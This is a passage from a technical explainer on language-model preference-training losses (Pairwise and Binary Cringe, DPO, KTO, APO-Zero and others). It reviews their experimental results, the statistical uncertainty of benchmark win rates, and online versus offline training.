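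Adolphs and colleagues released Binary Cringe in ParlAI, Meta's library for dialogue research, and it is listed in the release notes. The GitHub repository became read-only on 3 November 2023, nearly two months before the paper on the pairwise version appeared, so it is unlikely to contain that version. The binary code could still serve as a tested starting point for the token-level contrast.

### What to log

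The most important quantities to log are the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, preferably on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. They are best recorded separately because the margin between them can grow while both fall. TRL already logs both for DPO, but its reward margins measure change from the reference model, so they can't replace the raw margin that the Pairwise Cringe gate uses.

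Very different batches can have the same average margin and gate. With $b = -10$ and $\tau = 10$, a batch in which every margin is −10 has an average gate of 0.5, and so does a batch in which half the margins are −70 and half are +50. The gradient through the margin is at its strongest for every pair in the first batch and close to zero in the second. A histogram or the share of gates below 0.1 and above 0.9 would show the difference. If nearly all the gates are around 0.27 with these settings, the code is probably averaging log-probabilities while using values of $b$ and $\tau$ meant for sums.

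A developer can also estimate how many pairs contribute substantially to the gradient by dividing the square of the sum of the gates by the sum of their squares. In a batch of 512 with 50 gates at 0.95 and the rest at 0.01, the result is about 60. If it keeps falling, a shrinking group of pairs determines the direction of each step. Badly misordered pairs have the largest gates, and some are misordered because their labels are wrong, so a developer should read a sample of them.

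Response length needs tracking in both the training pairs and the model's own responses. If the margin correlates strongly with the difference in length between paired responses, a gate on sums is partly sorting pairs by length. If the model's responses grow steadily longer during training, that is a reason to check whether a higher win rate reflects better answers or only longer ones.

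## What did the experiments with Pairwise Cringe find?

In 2023, Xu and colleagues tested Pairwise Cringe on two models that are small by current standards. They trained GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model with about 350 million parameters, to repeat itself less, and Meta's Llama 7B to follow instructions. Pairwise Cringe clearly beat Binary Cringe at following instructions, but the two were close at reducing repetition. Its lead over DPO was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

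### Reducing repetition

For the repetition task, Xu and colleagues trained on 49,285 pairs that favoured less repetitive text. They scored each model on how often its output repeated three-word sequences (3-grams) and on F1 against human-written text. The table shows the results after one iteration.

| Source of text | Repeated 3-grams | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 15.21 | – |
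| Binary Cringe | 1.18 | 0.1125 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 1.39 | 0.1236 |
| Humans | 0.892 | – |

Binary Cringe did slightly better on the task both were trained for, closing 98% of the gap between the fine-tuned model and human text, compared with 97% for Pairwise Cringe. Pairwise Cringe's F1 was about 10% higher, which may mean that it did less damage to the rest of the model's writing. This is plausible because Binary Cringe keeps penalizing every rejected text at full weight, while Pairwise Cringe's gate reduces the penalty once a pair is well ordered. But both F1 scores are low, and word overlap, which F1 is based on, is a crude measure.

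This task is also a poor test of the conversion from binary to pairwise. A passage that repeats itself is bad whatever it is paired with, so splitting the pairs into good and bad examples loses little information. Nothing here closely resembles the passable answer about the smoke alarm, which was good next to one response and bad next to another. Instruction following has many such answers, so a pairwise loss could help more there.

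### How AlpacaFarm works

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built the instruction-following benchmark, *AlpacaFarm*, so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. They split the instructions into 10,000 with example answers for supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 for collecting preferences, 20,000 without labels, and 2,000 for tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 7B on the first set, had it write two responses to each instruction in the second, and paid crowd workers to choose between them.

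The benchmark also offers simulated preferences for the same purpose. Dubois and colleagues created 13 simulated annotators by prompting several commercial language models in different ways. They then reversed 25% of the resulting labels at random, because labels from a single consistent GPT-4 annotator had been misleading. With those labels, a model optimized too far for a reward model's score seemed to keep improving, whereas with human labels it eventually got worse.

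AlpacaFarm tests a trained model on 805 instructions from five public datasets. The simulated annotators, this time without the random reversals, compare each answer with one from Davinci003, an earlier OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, so 50% means parity with Davinci003. Llama 7B scores 11.3% before any fine-tuning and 36.7% after fine-tuning on the 10,000 examples. Preference training started from that fine-tuned model.

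The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, and a fourth human agreed with that majority 66% of the time. On any single comparison, the automatic judge is therefore only about as reliable as one crowd worker. It is more useful for ranking methods over many comparisons. When Dubois and colleagues ranked methods using simulated feedback for training and judging, and again using human feedback for both, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models such as GPT-4 and the untuned Llama, which are easy to rank. Among only the models they had trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94.

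### Training on the model's own responses

In the first iteration, Xu and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model on the human-labelled pairs. They then used the resulting model to generate responses to 20,000 new prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst response to each. For the second iteration, they started again from the fine-tuned model and trained it on the human-labelled pairs and the new pairs together.

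The second iteration restarts from the fine-tuned model, so the first affects it only through the responses it contributes. Any damage to the weights from the first round doesn't carry over directly, although bad habits can still appear in the new data. Keeping the original pairs also preserves some human judgement, since the reward model alone labels the new pairs.

Choosing the best and worst of four responses produces pairs with a wider quality gap, as measured by the reward model, than random pairs would have. If the reward model's scores are noisy, this also selects for large scoring errors, because a response that it scores far too high is more likely to rank first of the four than in the middle.

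Xu and colleagues applied the same procedure to DPO and called the result Iterative DPO. The table gives win rates for models trained on human preferences.

| Method | One iteration (%) | Two iterations (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | 45.9 | 47.7 | 1.8 |
| Cringe with a hard gate | 47.8 | 49.9 | 2.1 |
| DPO | 50.2 | 53.6 | 3.4 |
| Pairwise Cringe | 52.0 | 54.7 | 2.7 |

PPO scored 48.5%. Pairwise Cringe scored 3.5 points higher after one iteration, even though it had learned only from the 10,000 labelled pairs. PPO had more data, because it also learns from responses that it generates during training.

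Every method improved in the second iteration, but the experiment doesn't show why, because that iteration added responses from a better model, 20,000 prompts and a reward model's judgements all at once. A run with the same prompts and reward model but responses from the original fine-tuned model would have separated the benefit of fresh responses from the benefit of more data. Pang and colleagues made a comparison of this kind in their iterative training on mathematics, and the fresh responses helped more.

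Xu and colleagues also trained Pairwise Cringe for two iterations on AlpacaFarm's simulated preferences. Dubois and colleagues had measured a win rate of 46.8% for both PPO and DPO in that setting. Xu and colleagues did not test Binary Cringe or the hard gate on simulated labels, so only the human-label experiment gives evidence about the gate's contribution. The simulated setting is also slightly circular, because the same pool of annotators labels the training data and judges the result.

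### How much did the gate add?

After one iteration, Pairwise Cringe led Binary Cringe by 6.1 points. Adding a hard gate to the binary loss accounts for 1.9 points, and replacing the hard gate with a soft one accounts for the other 4.2. After two iterations, the lead was 7.0 points, with 2.2 from adding the hard gate and 4.8 from replacing it with a soft one.

Most of the improvement therefore came from making the gate soft. The hard gate, which only ignores pairs that the model already orders well, had a much smaller effect. These scores can't show whether the soft gate helped because of the gradient through the margin or the gradual weighting of pairs.

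Differences in settings probably don't explain the gap between the two runs. The soft-gate run put twice as much weight on the Cringe term as the hard-gate run in the first iteration and half as much in the second, but it won by a similar amount both times. If the weight had been responsible, the lead should have changed sign or at least size. The difference in thresholds during the second iteration is harder to rule out as a cause.

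However, the two iterations aren't independent confirmations. The second-iteration data came from the first-iteration models, so a model that did well in the first round, even by luck, would give its successor better responses to learn from.

### Is the lead over DPO real?

With the same data and number of iterations, Pairwise Cringe led DPO by 1.8 points after the first iteration and 1.1 after the second. The headline comparison between two iterations of Pairwise Cringe (54.7%) and one of DPO (50.2%) shows a much larger gap, but most of it comes from the second iteration.

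A win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. Dubois and colleagues report errors of 1.7 to 1.8 points for models in this range. If the errors of two models were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.5 points, more than twice the lead over Iterative DPO.

The errors aren't fully independent because both models answered the same prompts. Some prompts are easy for any model to win, and those don't contribute to the difference. The standard error of the difference depends on how often one model beats Davinci003 on a prompt where the other loses. If that happens on 30% of prompts, the standard error is about 1.9 points. A lead of 1.1 points is about nine prompts out of 805. For that lead to be twice the standard error, the two models could get different verdicts on no more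 than about 20 prompts, which is implausible for two separately trained models that sample their responses.

By the same calculation, the soft gate's 6.1-point lead over Binary Cringe is better supported. It is about 2.4 standard errors even if the errors are independent, and probably more after accounting for the shared prompts. The strength of evidence for the soft gate's 4.2-point lead over the hard gate falls between that comparison and the previous one, at 1.7 standard errors with independent errors and about 2.2 if the verdicts differ on 30% of prompts. The hard gate's 1.9-point lead over Binary Cringe could easily be noise.

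These errors cover only the choice of prompts. Training the same model again with a different random seed would give a somewhat different win rate, and comparing single runs can't show how much it would vary. A method with more settings to tune is also more likely to owe its best run to luck, and Pairwise Cringe has $\alpha$, $b$ and $\tau$, whereas DPO has only $\beta$.

### Would people agree with the judge?

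The automatic judge can also get small differences wrong. Dubois and colleagues compared the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples with one fine-tuned on all 52,000. The simulated annotators favored the 52,000-example model by 2.5 points, while people favored the 10,000-example model by 3.6. Each win rate has an error of 1.7 points, so the reversal may be chance. Even so, a lead of one or two points under this judge doesn't establish which model people would prefer.

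Absolute win rates depend on the judge even more. The model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples won 36.7% of comparisons according to simulated annotators and 44.3% according to people. PPO scored 46.8% when Dubois and colleagues trained and judged it with simulated annotators, and 55.1% when they used people for both. The 54.7% for Pairwise Cringe therefore doesn't show that people would prefer its answers to Davinci003's slightly more than half the time, and it shouldn't be compared with PPO's 55.1%, which came from human judges.

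A more specific worry is that annotators favor longer responses. Dubois and colleagues found that both crowd workers and simulated annotators did, and that preference training made responses longer. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 278 characters. Choosing the best of 16 responses with a reward model raised the average to 570, and PPO raised it to 637. (Their text gives the last figure in tokens, but they capped responses at 300 tokens, so it must be characters.) When asked for the common causes of stress, the fine-tuned model listed five in a short sentence, while the PPO model wrote a numbered list with an explanation of each.

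The longer answer to that question is arguably better, which makes the bias hard to remove. A judge that rewards useful detail and a judge that rewards padding will both favour it. ChatGPT's results suggest how large the effect could be. It won 61.4% of comparisons when instructed to stay within 1,000 characters, and 89% without the limit on AlpacaEval, a successor benchmark with slightly different simulated annotators. PPO scored only 44% with those annotators, so they didn't score models higher in general.

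A gate on summed log-probabilities gives extra weight to pairs with a long preferred response. DPO's reference margin mostly removes this effect. The 1.1-point difference could therefore come from Pairwise Cringe producing slightly longer answers. A length-corrected win rate, like the one AlpacaEval 2 later introduced, would show whether it does.

### Which controls are missing?

Setting $\alpha$ to zero would test whether the Cringe term contributes anything to Pairwise Cringe. The term is a tiny part of the loss, and the gate's gradient already lowers the probability of the rejected response. If a gated cross-entropy loss without the Cringe term also reached 52%, the token-by-token contrast would be unnecessary.

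Binary Cringe has a rough substitute for this control. Without the Cringe term, its loss reduces to fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which Dubois and colleagues tested as Binary FeedME. Binary FeedME scored 36.6%, no better than the 36.7% of the model it started from, while Binary Cringe scored 45.9% with an $\alpha$ of only 0.005. The comparison is loose because FeedME trained on simulated preferences with a quarter of the labels reversed. But when Dubois and colleagues trained it on human preferences and had people judge it, it scored 37.9%, below the starting model's 44.3%, so noisy labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

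Such a small term might matter partly because both responses in each pair came from the fine-tuned model itself. If a model trains on random samples of its own output, the cross-entropy gradient averages to zero, because the samples already occur with the probabilities that the model gives them. Fine-tuning on the preferred response therefore provides only a weak signal, which comes from the annotator's choice between two samples. A small but consistent push against the rejected responses could have a large effect by comparison. This doesn't show that the term still matters once the soft gate adds its own push.

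A second useful control would apply a gate without pairing responses to the same prompt. For example, the training code could compute the margin between a preferred response to one prompt and a rejected response to another. The gate would still reduce the weight of examples as the model learned to favour good text over bad. If this loss did as well as Pairwise Cringe, the benefit would come from reducing weights during training, and comparing responses to the same prompt, which the conversion was supposed to preserve, would be irrelevant.

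These runs, plus runs with a gate that passes no gradient, would have needed little compute. One fine-tuning run took less than 48 GPU-hours, so training each of the three variants with five random seeds would have taken at most about 720 GPU-hours.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

No independent team appears to have published a replication of either experiment. Chen and colleagues discussed the loss but didn't train a model with it, and SLIME's gate resembles the soft gate but multiplies a different term. The evidence for Pairwise Cringe therefore still comes from one group's 2023 experiments, which used one model per task.

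The repeated training procedure has had far more influence than the loss. In self-rewarding training, which researchers at Meta and New York University introduced in 2024, the language model grades its own responses in place of a reward model. DPO then trains it on the resulting pairs, and the improved model writes and grades the next batch. Pang and colleagues' method for mathematics follows the same pattern, except that a program grades the responses by checking their final answers.

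Three of the four people who developed Pairwise Cringe also worked on *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which studies how often responses need to be regenerated during training. The later paper cites the 2023 work for iterative DPO and for pairing the best response with the worst, but its experiments use DPO and a newer algorithm, not the Cringe loss.

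### How often should the model write new responses?

Xu and colleagues refreshed their data once, between two full training runs. Lanchantin and colleagues made the interval between refreshes a setting, $s$. It is the number of training steps between updates of the response-writing copy of the model to the latest weights. Offline training never updates that copy, while online training updates it at every step ($s = 1$). They call the settings in between semi-online.

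This design is cleaner than comparing one iteration with two. The offline and online runs use the same source of prompts and the same labelling method, so the main difference is which version of the model wrote the responses. All the runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a later and much stronger model than Llama 7B.

Lanchantin and colleagues also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that became popular for training models to reason. GRPO generates a group of responses to each prompt, scores each one, and then makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Like DPO, it compares responses to the same prompt, but it uses their scores as well as their order. The researchers ran GRPO only online.

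The experiments used two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with a known one, and DPO trained on a random correct solution paired with a random incorrect one. If the solutions to a problem were all right or all wrong, no pair was possible and the training code skipped the problem. For general instructions, the experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model chose the best and worst responses.

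The table shows accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and scores on two instruction-following benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard. A dash marks a setting with no reported result.

| Training | MATH500 (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
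| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Refreshing the responses helped on every benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, online DPO's win rate was almost 30 points higher than offline DPO's, and on MATH500 its accuracy was 5 points higher. Both gaps are several times the standard errors, which are at most 1.6 points.

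How often the copy was updated mattered less, at least in mathematics, where updating it every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. For general instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online DPO as similar, but with $s = 10$ the Arena-Hard score was over seven points below the online score, well outside the reported 95% intervals. They also found $s = 100$ too unstable to use on this task, where one pass through the prompts took only 32 steps.

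DPO and GRPO performed about equally. Online DPO led by eight points on AlpacaEval 2 and trailed by four on Arena-Hard, and their math scores differed by about a point or less. The choice of loss seems to have mattered less than whether the responses were freshly generated. The AlpacaFarm results suggest the same on a smaller scale, since a second iteration gained 2.7 points for Pairwise Cringe and 3.4 for DPO, while the two losses never differed by more than 1.8 points.

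The practical advantage of semi-online training is speed. When the copy of the model that generates responses stays fixed for 100 steps, a developer can generate and score the responses for all 100 in parallel without waiting for each weight update. The speedup grows with model size because generating responses takes up more of the total training time.

### What fresh responses change about the loss

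Some features of a loss may matter less in online training. Adding cross-entropy on the preferred response gave Pang and colleagues a large improvement, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it in their online and semi-online mathematics runs. They attribute this to the preferred responses' log-probabilities, which didn't fall much even without it. If that holds more widely, the cross-entropy built into Pairwise Cringe would be less useful in online training than in the offline runs of 2023. Lanchantin and colleagues also tried pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, and combining that loss with GRPO, but neither change made a substantial difference.

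The reference model mattered more. In the mathematics runs, keeping it fixed during online training raised the risk that responses would suddenly become very short and validation scores would drop at the same time. Updating the reference model along with the copy that writes responses reduced this risk. Each update also resets the sigmoid in DPO's gradient to its starting value of 0.5 for every pair, so if the update happens at every step, DPO weights all pairs equally and its gate has no effect.

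A version of Pairwise Cringe trained online would behave differently because the developer sets a fixed threshold $b$. It would still weight new pairs unequally according to their raw margins, which would depend heavily on response length if log-probabilities were summed. Nobody appears to have tested whether this weighting helps when every response comes from the current model.

Length became a problem again during online training against a reward model, as responses to general instructions grew longer because the model exploited the reward model's bias toward long answers. Lanchantin and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward after correcting for length, without changing the training loss. The benchmark gains remained after AlpacaEval's own length correction, so longer answers probably explain only part of them.

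A model with a high win rate can also have gotten worse at other tasks. After online training on WildChat prompts alone, the model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%, while its instruction-following scores rose sharply. Training on instruction-following and math tasks together brought accuracy to 57.3% and kept the gains in instruction following. The Llama 7B results for Pairwise Cringe rely on AlpacaFarm's win rate, which would not have shown such a drop.

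## Do pairwise objectives outperform binary-feedback objectives in general?

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tuned eight losses under one protocol. Pairwise objectives clearly beat binary-feedback ones at some model sizes and roughly tied with them at others. In earlier tests, the binary-feedback objectives KTO and BCO matched or beat DPO, in one case with the same dataset and model family. The mathematics of the losses limits the possible causes of a difference between pairwise and binary-feedback objectives.

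### A bound between the two losses

Jung and colleagues prove that on paired data, binary cross-entropy is always larger than the DPO loss. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be DPO's implicit rewards for the preferred and rejected responses, which are their log-ratios to the reference model multiplied by $\beta$. Because $-\log \sigma(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, the cross-entropy for treating the first response as good and the second as bad is

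$$\mathcal{L}_{BCE} = \log(1 + e^{-r_w}) + \log(1 + e^{r_l}) = \log\big(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)} + e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}\big)$$

The DPO loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)})$, which is the same expression without the last two terms. Both terms are positive, so the cross-entropy is larger for every pair and therefore larger on average.

A model with a cross-entropy close to zero must also have a DPO loss close to zero, but the reverse doesn't hold. Rewards of 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one give a DPO loss of 0.127 and a cross-entropy of 0.627. Rewards of 3 and 1 give the same DPO loss, because the difference is still 2, but the cross-entropy rises to 1.362 because it penalizes the rejected response's positive reward, even though the model has ordered the pair correctly.

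BCO's reward shift removes part of this penalty. Subtracting a constant $\delta$ from both rewards leaves the DPO loss unchanged, so the bound holds for any $\delta$. It is tightest when $\delta$ is the midpoint of the two rewards. For rewards of 3 and 1, a $\delta$ of 2 brings the cross-entropy back to 0.627. However, BCO uses a single $\delta$ for the whole dataset. If one prompt has rewards of 3 and 1 and another has −1 and −3, the overall midpoint is zero, so both pairs keep a cross-entropy of 1.362.

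The bound also doesn't make the two losses interchangeable during training. With rewards of 2 and −2 and no shift, the gradient with respect to each reward has a magnitude of 0.119 under cross-entropy and 0.018 under DPO, so cross-entropy's gradient is more than six times as large on a pair that the model already orders well. The theorem doesn't extend to KTO either. With equal weights of 1, KTO's loss on a pair can't exceed 2, whereas the DPO loss grows without limit as the model misorders the pair more badly, so KTO's loss can't bound it from above.

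### What happens when both scores move together

Gorbatovski and colleagues turn the difference between rewards of (1, −1) and (3, 1) into a general property. Imagine adding the same small amount to the scores of all responses to one prompt. A pairwise loss doesn't change, because its derivatives with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite. For binary cross-entropy, the derivatives add up to

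$$\sigma(r_w) - 1 + \sigma(r_l)$$

With rewards of 3 for the preferred response and 1 for the rejected one, the loss pushes the preferred response up with a strength of 0.047 and the rejected one down with a strength of 0.731. The difference is 0.684, so the loss would fall if both rewards fell by the same small amount. With rewards of 1 and −1, the two strengths are equal and the difference is zero.

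A pairwise loss neither rewards nor penalizes a shift common to both responses' log-probabilities, but updating the model's weights can still cause one as a side effect. Under DPO, both responses often become less likely because their gradients are entangled.

Whether a loss should respond to a common shift depends on what the labels mean. When a developer splits pairs into good and bad examples, the loss fits an absolute level, although the annotator only compared the two answers. A real thumbs-down does provide information about the level. If two answers about the smoke alarm are both dangerous, both should become less likely, and only a loss that responds to their common level can directly penalize a high likelihood for both.

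### Eight losses under one protocol

Four of the losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared are pairwise: DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation). ORPO scores a response by the log-odds of its length-averaged probability $p$, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and applies a logistic loss to the difference between two scores. Its binary-feedback counterpart, ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), applies binary cross-entropy to the same log-odds. ORPO and ASFT are related in the same way as DPO and cross-entropy in Jung and colleagues' theorem.

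The other three binary-feedback losses use log-ratios to the reference model. NCA (noise contrastive alignment) is a form of cross-entropy with an extra term that restrains the preferred response's score. Cal-DPO pulls the preferred and rejected scores towards fixed targets, one positive and one negative. It also contains DPO's pairwise term, but at the settings that worked best with the 8-billion-parameter model, the pull towards the targets starts out more than 6,000 times as strong. APO-Zero, a version of anchored preference optimisation, has the loss

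$$\mathcal{L}_{APO} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l)$$

The comparison doesn't include KTO by name, but this loss is the same as KTO's on a split pair with equal weights and the baseline fixed at zero, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The comparison doesn't include BCO or either Cringe loss.

For general instructions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a collection of instructional conversations, and then trained them on UltraFeedback's pairs. For summarisation, they used the 3B Llama on Reddit posts. For mathematics, they trained 7B and 14B Qwen 2.5 models on step-by-step solutions and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks, from GSM8K to competition problems. For nearly every loss, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with four learning rates and kept the best run. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

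The table gives scores in per cent. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for length, and the summarisation scores are win rates against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Summaries, 3B | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 91.2 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
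| IPO (pairwise) | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 91.4 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 91.6 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 90.2 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (binary) | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 92.6 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA (binary) | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 91.8 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (binary) | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 91.4 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT (binary) | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

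With both the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every binary-feedback loss on both instruction-following benchmarks. With Llama, the pairwise losses led by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard.

Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the grouping. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. At 8B, the real division gave the largest lead of all 70 on each of four scores, so $p = 1/70$, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can produce. The test treats each loss as one observation and doesn't measure how much a loss's result would vary between training runs. The four scores also come from the same eight models, so they aren't four separate confirmations.

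The results for the 3B model are mixed. Pairwise losses led by half a point on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 ($p = 0.057$) and by 0.01 points out of ten on MT-Bench ($p = 0.443$). They led by about 1.5 points on Arena-Hard and uncorrected AlpacaEval 2, with p-values as low as 0.014. On summarisation, seven of the eight losses scored between 90% and 93%, and APO-Zero scored highest. With 500 summaries, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

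In mathematics, a program can check the answers, so a judge's preference for long or polished responses doesn't affect the scores. The pairwise losses scored 0.8 points higher on average with the 7B model, though the two groups' scores overlapped, and 1.5 points higher with the 14B model, with no overlap. The 14B lead came mostly from the harder problems. Cal-DPO scored highest on GSM8K, but on MATH500 the pairwise losses scored 54% to 55% and the others 50% to 51%.

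The cleanest evidence comes from runs that changed only the form of the loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the scoring rule of AlphaPO, a variant of SimPO-style training, and used it in both a pairwise logistic loss and a binary cross-entropy loss. With the 14B model, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% on mathematics and the binary version 29.2%. With a scoring rule from another DPO variant, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7B, both differences were about 0.3 points. ORPO and ASFT also share a scoring rule, and their scores on AlpacaEval 2 differed by more than seven points at 8B.

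Unequal tuning probably doesn't account for the lead. On the 8B model, SimPO had one learning rate and DPO and IPO had three, so the pairwise losses had fewer chances to score well by luck. The researchers appear to have chosen the best runs by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, which inflates every figure on that benchmark. But when they averaged each loss's top three runs, the lowest average for a pairwise loss (25.7%) was still higher than the highest for a binary-feedback loss (22.8%).

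The range of learning rates is a bigger concern. At 8B, DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate in the search, while APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO did best at the lowest. The best rate for any of these methods may lie outside the range, so a wider search could increase or reduce the gap.

### Does prompt bias explain the gap?

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from shift invariance. Responses to some prompts score higher on average than responses to others, which they call prompt bias. A binary-feedback loss trains the model to remove this bias, because good responses should score high and bad ones low whatever the prompt. Removing it uses capacity that could otherwise go towards ordering difficult pairs. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it doesn't train the model to remove the bias.

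One experiment compared the losses using tiny neural networks with one to eight hidden units. Each network received one number for the prompt and another for a response's quality, and learned to score the response. One version of the data included a bias, with 0.9 added to the quality numbers of both responses for half the prompts. All the losses reached the same accuracy without this bias, but pairwise losses did better with it at intermediate sizes, such as three hidden units. With one unit, the results overlapped, and with more than four, networks trained with any of the losses could both remove the bias and order the pairs.

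This resembles the pattern in the language models, where the groups separated at 8 billion parameters but hardly differed on the hardest or easiest combinations of task and model. The match is weaker evidence because the researchers judged which combinations were too easy, too hard or intermediate after seeing the results. A better test would be to measure difficulty first and then predict where the gap should appear. One clear prediction is that, on the same data, the gap should close again for models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

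Measurements on the trained models give some direct support. In the 8B models, differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores under pairwise losses than under binary-feedback losses. The 3B results were mixed.

The settings that worked best at 8B cast doubt on prompt bias as the full explanation for the gap, though. Suppose training has moved the log-ratios of a pair to −50 and −150. With its best $\beta$ of 0.0003, Cal-DPO pushes the preferred response up with a strength of 3,433 and the rejected one down with a strength of 3,033. For NCA and APO-Zero, the two pushes differ by about 5%. A pairwise loss would make them exactly equal, so these losses are already nearly unaffected by a shift common to both log-ratios. Either training moved the log-ratios much further than in this example, which a small $\beta$ permits, or something other than prompt bias also contributes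 to the gap.

### The case for binary feedback

The results in KTO's favour came mostly from two sets of experiments, which used different starting points. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion on a mixture of three human preference datasets. For KTO, they split each pair into a good and a bad example. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the responses that fine-tuning would have used as targets.

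After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO were about equally good. Without it, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Applying DPO directly to a base model made responses much longer, and they tended to ramble and include invented conversations. KTO kept the length roughly constant, and for the two larger Llama models it worked about as well without supervised fine-tuning as with it.

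One experiment tested whether KTO depended on having both halves of each pair. It discarded up to 90% of the good examples and raised the weight on the rest to 13.33. A Llama 7B model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full data. This tolerance of imbalance is useful, but DPO was a weak baseline at this size, because in the same setting preference training of any kind had given models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no improvement over fine-tuning alone.

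A test on Mistral 7B is more convincing. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained KTO on only one response per prompt from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. This removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to the fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error are about 3.7 points, so GPT-4's judgments don't reliably separate these models. In 214 comparisons for each model, people preferred full-data KTO to the targets 72.9% of the time and DPO 62.1%, a larger and statistically significant gap.

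Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that when labels contradict each other, KTO always pushes the model towards the majority's preferred response, whereas DPO can leave the minority's choice more likely. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B and the rest prefer B. DPO's best model multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 58 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If the reference model made B more than 58 times as likely as A, B remains more likely after training. This can easily happen with long responses, since it takes a difference of only 4.1 in summed log-probability.

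That comparison sets DPO's end point against KTO's direction. DPO also pushes towards A at first, and stops when its reward difference matches the 60% majority. KTO with equal weights never stops, although its push fades, so it would turn a slight majority into a near-certainty. A developer may prefer KTO's behaviour here if they want the majority's answer, but not if they want the model to reflect a divided population.

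Jung and colleagues' tests on paired data show how much the common level of the scores can matter. When they trained StableLM-2 and Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback and on Anthropic's human comparisons, plain cross-entropy improved the models less than DPO did. Adding the reward shift, which corrects for a shift common to the whole dataset, raised the gains on both datasets and was enough to beat DPO for StableLM on Anthropic's data and Mistral on UltraFeedback. KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic's data, though the low learning rate may have held it back.

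### The same loss, with opposite results

Part of this conflict concerns a single loss, which Ethayarajh and colleagues obtained by fixing KTO's baseline at zero and which Gorbatovski and colleagues call APO-Zero. Both teams used it to train a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on UltraChat, with preference pairs from UltraFeedback. In the first study, the model trained with this loss won 12.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 7.8% for DPO, but in the second, DPO did better.

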